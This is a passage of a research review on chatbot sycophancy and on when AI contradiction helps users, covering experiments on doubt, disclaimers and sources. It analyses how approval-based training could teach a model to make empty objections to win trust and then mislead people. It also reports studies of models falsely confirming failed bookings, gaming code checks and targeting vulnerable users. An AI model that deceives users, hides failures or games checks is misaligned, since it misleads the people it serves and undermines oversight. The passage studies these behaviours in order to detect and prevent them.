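| AI without doubt | 89% | 67% | 64% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90% | 52% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 89% | 60% | 68% |

The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the first two columns don't average exactly to the third. For people who saw no AI, a "match" means they gave the answer the AI would have given.

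When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, overall agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, almost entirely because people agreed less often with its wrong answers. A helpful intervention should have this effect, but the comparison between right and wrong answers was exploratory. Impersonal doubt had a similar but weaker effect, which was not statistically significant overall. People still did slightly better without the AI, because it was wrong half the time.

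Doubt placed at random could make people more discriminating, probably because it led them to check answers. Participants had links to sources and could search the internet. When the doubt was expressed in the first person, they reported using their own searches for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. An answer that fails a check is more likely to be wrong, so extra checking can improve judgment even when the answer that prompted it was correct.

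Admitting doubt about some answers didn't make the others more persuasive. Kim, Liao and colleagues found that when an AI sometimes expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with 79.5% of the answers it gave without doubt, compared with 80.9% for an AI that never expressed doubt. They were also less willing to use the first-person AI in future (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25), though they thought it no less trustworthy. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Most of those who offered a reason for its doubt thought it couldn't answer the question, and only a few suspected that it was trying to protect its reputation.

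The exact wording of an expression of doubt also affects how much it lowers reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's". This sensitivity would be very useful if the phrases matched how likely the answers were to be correct, but otherwise a chatbot could make people ignore good answers or accept bad ones by changing a few words.

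### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

People can't always check an AI's advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw GPT-4o advice that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. They could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

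One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence. A fourth group read the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

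| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Switching gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made people reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted (*p* = .04), and not with the jars. Because the researchers made several such comparisons, this one significant result could be due to chance. A fixed sentence under every answer seems unlikely to have taught people to tell good logic from bad, though it might have prompted some to reread the argument.

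The jar study shows that an obstacle can discourage people from using good and bad advice alike. If we count advice as accepted when people moved more than halfway towards it, those given plain advice accepted 80% of the estimates that would have improved theirs and 61% of the rest. When people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, both figures were 45%, so the switching gap was zero. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

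This fits Wolczynski and colleagues' idea that the effort of evaluating advice makes people less willing to take it. But it also suggests that effort mainly affects how much advice people accept and does little to help them tell good advice from bad.

The highlighted words were also an unreliable guide to mistakes. A language model can give several possible next words similar probabilities even when they all lead to the same conclusion, and it can give a high probability to every word in a false sentence. People who saw the highlighting rated the AI as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more when they had chosen wrongly whether to rely on the AI than when they had chosen correctly.

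### Sources and visible inconsistencies

People do better when the response gives them something specific to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answer and whether it linked to sources.

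| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so in the first row participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Neither a general warning nor an explanation reliably does both.

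Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

Some of Theta's explanations also contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contained an inconsistency like this.

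An inconsistency works rather like a warranted contradiction, because it shows the user a specific mistake that they can confirm without trusting the AI. It is more useful in this respect than "I'm not sure", which doesn't indicate where the problem might be. However, only three questions had explanations with inconsistencies, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so those three wrong answers may have been easier to reject anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contained an inconsistency, so the experiment can't show how often a harmless one would lead people to reject a right answer.

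### What these responses share with contradiction

If declining to answer or admitting doubt made an AI more credible, as contradicting users is supposed to, people should have become more willing to believe what it told them afterwards. The experiments on refusal, abstention and stated doubt could each have detected this effect, but none did. The closest result is the greater acceptance among self-rated experts, but they were no more confident in the advice.

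First-person doubt mostly reduced agreement with wrong answers when people could look things up, but the missing answers in the jar task made people less likely to accept both good and bad advice. Doubt seems to have the same main benefit as contradiction when it leads people to evidence, although the AI contributes less. If a chatbot says "I'm not sure about this dose," the user still has to find the mistake, which a chatbot that says "you forgot to convert pounds to kilograms" has already identified.

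Accepting an AI's agreement is easy, but a contradiction makes the user compare two answers and choose between them. If confident people have limited patience for this, an AI that questions every acceptable choice may have less influence when it finds a serious error. Abstaining on minor matters could then make its important contradictions more effective, provided the user knows that abstention doesn't mean approval. The AI can make this clear by displaying "No advice available" instead of simply omitting a warning.

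## Whether training would reward useful contradiction or trust-winning contradiction

How often a chatbot contradicts people, and over what, depends largely on what its developer rewarded in training. Most developers include people's approval in that reward. Rewarding approval mostly teaches a model to agree, but under some conditions it could teach a model to object whether or not people have made a mistake, so that they will believe it later.

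### Why approval mostly rewards agreement

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its replies get high scores from it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of these comparisons. They had a language model label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

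The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and two that corrected the mistake, one with an explanation and one without. The preference model scored agreement above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Each agreeing reply was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which made it harder for the corrections to score higher.

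Rewarding approval would therefore somewhat encourage a model to contradict people, provided it explains why. Human judges also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. However, the judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who have just learned that they are wrong may judge more harshly.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this kind of training makes a model more agreeable. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

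Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time before training, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. If *β* is 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e* (about 2.7), and agreement rises to 64%. If correction earned 0.5 more instead, agreement would fall to about 20%. In a model that agreed only 2% of the time before training, rewarding agreement by the same margin would raise the rate to just 5%, so biased raters would do less harm to a model that already strongly favors the correct answer.

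This example assumes that all agreeing replies earn the same reward. If rewards vary, a few very highly rated agreeing replies can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. The same mathematics applies to any other behaviour, so training makes objections more common if replies that contain them tend to earn higher rewards.

Training for approval is only one source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every version with further training gave up its answers more often. Fixing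 the approval signal might therefore stop a chatbot from giving in when users object, but still leave it leaning towards answers they suggest in their questions.

OpenAI had a public failure with approval signals in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update.

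In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. One remedy is to reward a model for how people feel about it after weeks of use. But a reward that covers many exchanges could also reinforce objections because they make users more likely to believe the model later.

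### When an objection earns more than it costs

Suppose a chatbot makes four trivial objections to a user's report, about comma placement, for example. Each objection lowers the user's approval and reduces the chatbot's reward by 0.1, or 0.4 in total. The objections also make the chatbot seem independent, so the user's chance of accepting a later false claim rises from 50% to 90%. If the chatbot receives a reward of 2 whenever the user accepts that claim, the increase adds 0.8 to its expected reward. Its net gain is 0.4, but the user has become no better at telling its true claims from its false ones.

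With these reward values, the objections increase total reward only if they raise acceptance by more than 20 percentage points, which is impossible if people already believe nearly everything the model says. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people accepted 83% of the chatbot's contradictions in the first conversation. Even perfect trust would add only 17 points to that, for a gain of 0.34, which is less than the reward lost by objecting. Objecting to win trust therefore makes the most sense for a model whose users are suspicious of it.

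It also requires a reward that covers many turns. If the developer scores each reply separately, every objection loses 0.1 and gets no credit for what the user believes later, so training removes it. If the reward covers the whole conversation but discounts later turns, the four objections raise the total reward only if each turn counts for at least about 77% as much as the one before.

The model must also have a goal that the user doesn't share, since here it gains when the user believes something false. That goal can be as ordinary as getting a good rating. A coding assistant that gets one whenever the user thinks a program works will also get one for a broken program that the user thinks works. If the reward depended on whether the program worked, the model would gain nothing from a false claim and would have no reason to make it more believable.

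Finally, users must be unable to check the claim. Suppose that when a user catches the lie, the model loses 2 instead of gaining 2. If users catch a fraction *d* of the false claims they accept, each acceptance is worth 2 − 4*d* on average. The objections stop increasing the model's reward once users catch more than a quarter of those claims.

Even when all these conditions hold, training can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. A model that makes a trivial objection in one reply out of ten will make four in a row about once in 10,000 conversations. If objections had an effect only when all four occurred, training would seldom reward them. But if each objection raised acceptance by ten points, each would add 0.2 to the reward and subtract 0.1, and the model could learn the habit one objection at a time.

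The example uses trivial objections because they reduce the user's approval very little. Telling someone the main argument of their report is wrong would probably reduce it much more than correcting a comma. A model that objects to win trust would therefore tend to avoid the objections that would help the user most.

### Advisers who want to please, deceive or be believed

Economists have studied the same problem in human advisers. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions when pay depends on the supervisor's judgment. As summarised in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, the model works like this:

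1. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a machine.
2. A worker can investigate, and gets a more accurate estimate by working harder.
3. The boss wants to reward that effort but has only a rougher estimate of their own and will never learn the true number.
4. The boss therefore pays the worker more the closer the two estimates are.

If a worker's evidence points to 140 but the worker suspects the boss favours 100, the worker does better to report a number in between. People who rate a chatbot are in the boss's position whenever they can't find out the right answer. They have often just told the chatbot what they think, so it doesn't have to guess.

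Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to leave approval out of the reward on questions that raters can't judge. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the firm doesn't have to give up incentive pay. They show that with the right contract, a worker will both make the effort and report the truth. Whether paying for advice produces yes-men therefore depends on how the firm designs the reward.

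A yes-man never wins trust through disagreement. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers an adviser whose motives are unknown and who can show reliability only through actions. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but one who is really an enemy may eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive with a lie.

How much an adviser's good record should reassure a user depends on how likely an enemy would be to produce the same record. Suppose the user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or an enemy. If an enemy would have a 20% chance of telling a detectable lie in each report, four accurate reports raise the chance that the adviser is honest from 50% to 71%. The chance stays at 50% if an enemy would report accurately until the stakes were high.

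In Sobel's theory, the user at least gets good information while the adviser builds a reputation. Building one through trivial objections takes much less effort, and a rational user shouldn't give much credit for them, because an enemy could make them just as easily. They would reassure only a user who thinks all bad advisers are flatterers who always agree. The example of the four objections therefore depends on users misjudging what an objection proves.

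Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that an adviser can have a reason to mislead even when she wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. Suppose the decision-maker suspects her of being biased towards one option. Recommending that option makes her look biased, even if she has good reasons for it, so she may recommend the other one. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. In the repeated version of the model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants her later, honest advice to be taken seriously.

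Now suppose users suspect the AI of flattery. An honest AI thinks a user's plan is sound, and saying so is worth 1 to the user. Tomorrow it will give advice worth 10, which the user will follow 60% of the time if the AI agreed today and 90% of the time if it objected. A needless objection therefore loses the user 1 today and gains them 3 tomorrow, on average. But if honest AIs object to sound and bad plans alike, users can no longer identify the bad plans from the AIs' objections.

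A model could therefore learn to make empty objections without having any goal that conflicts with the user's. It would need such a goal only to exploit the trust those objections win. Rewarding a model for the good it does people over a long relationship would remove the incentive to deceive them about later decisions, but it would leave the incentive to object to good plans to win their trust.

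### What models have learned from feedback

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model learned to disagree with people to win their trust and then misled them. But models have learned to mislead people in other ways when they were rewarded for gaining approval.

The best evidence from real people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate.

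Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and didn't ask the models to deceive anyone, but the models' wrong outputs became more convincing. With one of the rewards used for the reading task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write code that was harder to read but contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments but had little time to check.

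*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes something closer to unwarranted contradiction. The researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

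When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and talked users out of their trips instead. Its objections hid a failure and had nothing to do with whether the plans were bad. They didn't build trust, but they show that training for approval can reward contradiction that doesn't help the user.

In conversations about personal problems, where only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbots also learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. They gave harmful encouragement to those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A model might similarly learn to make empty objections only to people who are impressed by them.

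Williams and colleagues mostly used conversations of one or two exchanges, which are too short for a strategy of building trust first. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable to rule out such a strategy. The users were also simulated, and real people might reward different things.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model will give something up now to be trusted later. In the game, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports either high or low confidence. It collects a fee whenever the user delegates, even if the attempt fails. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees how well it does only when she delegates.

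An agent that admits low confidence usually loses the fee but avoids a visible failure. The admission may even improve its reputation, because a user who expects dishonest agents to bluff will take it as a sign of honesty. A chatbot that accepts a little disapproval to gain trust later would be making the same kind of trade.

The researchers prove that complete honesty can't last in this game when the agent cares only about fees. If users expected every agent to be honest, they would blame any failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without losing their trust. The researchers also show that an agent can benefit from false modesty, which means reporting low confidence in a task it expects to do well, only if users believe that fewer than half of agents are honest.

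A language model then played the agent and was told its exact chance of success. It claimed high confidence in 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete, so it almost never understated its chances. It bluffed more often once the current fee mattered enough compared with the next one, which suggests that it weighed its reputation against immediate gain. Some of its honest admissions may therefore have been meant to earn trust for later tasks.

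This evidence shows how a model behaves when a prompt spells out the incentives, not what it learns in training, and the "user" was a mathematical rule. The results also suggest that wariness is a limited defence. The agent's bluffing eliminated 68% of what users could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent behaved could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. Objections that no longer depended on the user's mistakes would lack that information too.

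Training can also improve the skills such a strategy would need. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a small model much better at persuading another model, and that the improvement carried over to models it hadn't practised on. The small model did this partly by giving more information and calibrating its claims better. This is more reassuring than inventing evidence, but it also means that a model that learned only to persuade can give careful, candid-sounding advice.

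### Teaching a model when to disagree

The simplest correction is to reward agreement less. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. Their definition of sycophancy covers only agreement with false beliefs, so whoever applies the penalty needs to know which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would reward the model for contradicting people who are right.

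Other methods train a model to keep its answer when a user objects. But the user may have a good reason, and a model that ignores it will go on contradicting someone who has just proved it wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how well models judge when to change an answer. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

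Before extra training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over four sets of questions, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when shown the evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues then trained it on pairs of replies, with one in each pair marked as better. Some pairs rewarded resisting pressure, and others rewarded accepting evidence. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, on two of the four sets.

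| Llama-3.1-8B trained to | Gave in to pressure: maths problems | Accepted evidence: maths problems | Gave in to pressure: obscure facts | Accepted evidence: obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Accept evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 | −26.4 | +11.5 |
| Do both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On the maths problems, training the model to resist pressure also made it resist good evidence, and training it to accept evidence made it give in to pressure more often. On obscure facts, every kind of training improved both abilities. The worst result was on fact-checking questions, where training against pressure reduced how often the model gave in by 32.9 points but reduced how often it accepted good evidence by 53.7 points.

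The researchers repeated this with three other small models. Training on both kinds of pair at once helped, but it failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was the hardest to improve. Before training, it gave in to pressure only 17.1% of the time, and the training meant to make it firmer made it give in more often on all four question sets.

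Ma, Zou and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. On one set of questions, they identified the 50 artificial neurons most involved in giving in to pressure and the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. The two groups shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. If a model uses many of the same neurons for both behaviors, weakening one will often weaken the other. The researchers had modest success separating the two by directly adjusting the models' internal activity.

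The evidence in these tests always pointed to the right answer. Real users also bring mistaken evidence, so telling a good objection from a bad one will be harder in practice.

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models questions along with a suggested answer. Half the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, and half would have introduced one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% and 98%, respectively.

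Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, partly because it seldom changes its answer for anyone. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made models less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in sycophancy (0.87 for the commercial models).

### Rewarding approval, correctness or the user's final answer

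Developers could avoid some of these problems by changing what they reward. Suppose a model has found that small, accurate but unimportant objections make people believe it more. Whether it has any reason to make them depends on the reward:

| What the developer rewards | What the developer has to know | Do empty objections pay? | Does misleading the user pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each reply | The user's rating | No, they cost approval | Yes, if the user doesn't notice |
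| Approval over a long period | The user's later ratings | Yes, if users rate what they believe more highly | Yes, if the user doesn't notice |
| Correctness of the AI's answers | The right answer | No, but they cost nothing | No |
| The user's final accuracy | The right answer and the user's final answer | Yes, if the AI is usually right | No |
| The switching gap | The right answer and the user's first and final answers | No | No |

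Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to say false things, as long as the developer can measure it. Wen and colleagues rewarded models for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate how people check code, and the models learned to write incorrect programs that passed such checks. Rewarding correctness also doesn't measure whether the user understood the answer. A model can earn the full reward for correctly objecting to a comma while failing to mention a serious mistake that the user didn't ask about.

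The user's final accuracy seems a better target because it is what most people want from advice. But it can reward a model for being believed as well as for being right. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, users scored higher just by deferring more often to an AI that was usually right. Training for final accuracy would therefore encourage a model to win trust with empty objections. Users would be worse off if they carried that trust over to a subject on which the model was usually wrong.

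Rewarding the switching gap would remove this incentive, because credibility alone doesn't widen the gap. The model would get more reward by giving reasons users can check or by expressing doubt about its weakest answers.

A model could exploit this reward too, by making answers in which it has low confidence look absurd instead of improving them. That would widen the gap, so the developer would also have to reward correctness. Collecting the data would be expensive, because people would have to answer each question twice and the developer would need enough cases in which the AI was wrong. Simulated users would cost less, but a model trained on them might learn only what persuades simulated users.

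### Tests for objections that don't depend on errors

A sycophancy test that only counts how often a model agrees with users would score empty objections as an improvement. A better test would give the model pairs of documents that are identical except that one contains a mistake, and compare how often it objects to each.

The researchers could then change how much the model stands to gain from being trusted. Suppose it normally objects to 40% of the flawed documents and 10% of the sound ones, and these figures rise to 45% and 35% when the researchers add that the user will soon ask it for advice on a large investment. The model objects more often, but the gap between flawed and sound documents shrinks from 30 points to 10. Since the documents haven't changed, most of the new objections come from the prospect of the later request.

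Another test would vary who sees the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did this for agreement. They told models that only factual accuracy counted, and that either the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false suggestion had about the same effect either way, which is some evidence that these models weren't agreeing just to please the user. The same method would work for objections. A model that criticises sound work when the user will see the reply, but not when only a grader will, is probably trying to impress the user.

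One test suggested by Morris's model is to tell the AI that the user suspects it of flattery. This should not change how often the AI objects to sound work. If it objects more, it is responding to the user's opinion of it.

Researchers could also test whether a model objects only to trivial mistakes. They would plant one serious mistake among several trivial ones, ask the model privately to rank them by importance, and then see which it mentions to the user. If the model ranks the serious mistake first but mentions only trivial ones, it is choosing the objections least likely to displease the user.

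Even a model that failed all these tests might not be trying to exploit anyone, and might only have learned a habit of mild criticism from raters who like a little pushback. To tell the difference, researchers would have to continue the conversation until the model could gain from a false claim, and see whether such claims are more common after empty objections. The conversations would also need to resemble those in the model's training. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, standard sycophancy tests often showed no change in chatbots that had learned to manipulate people, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.
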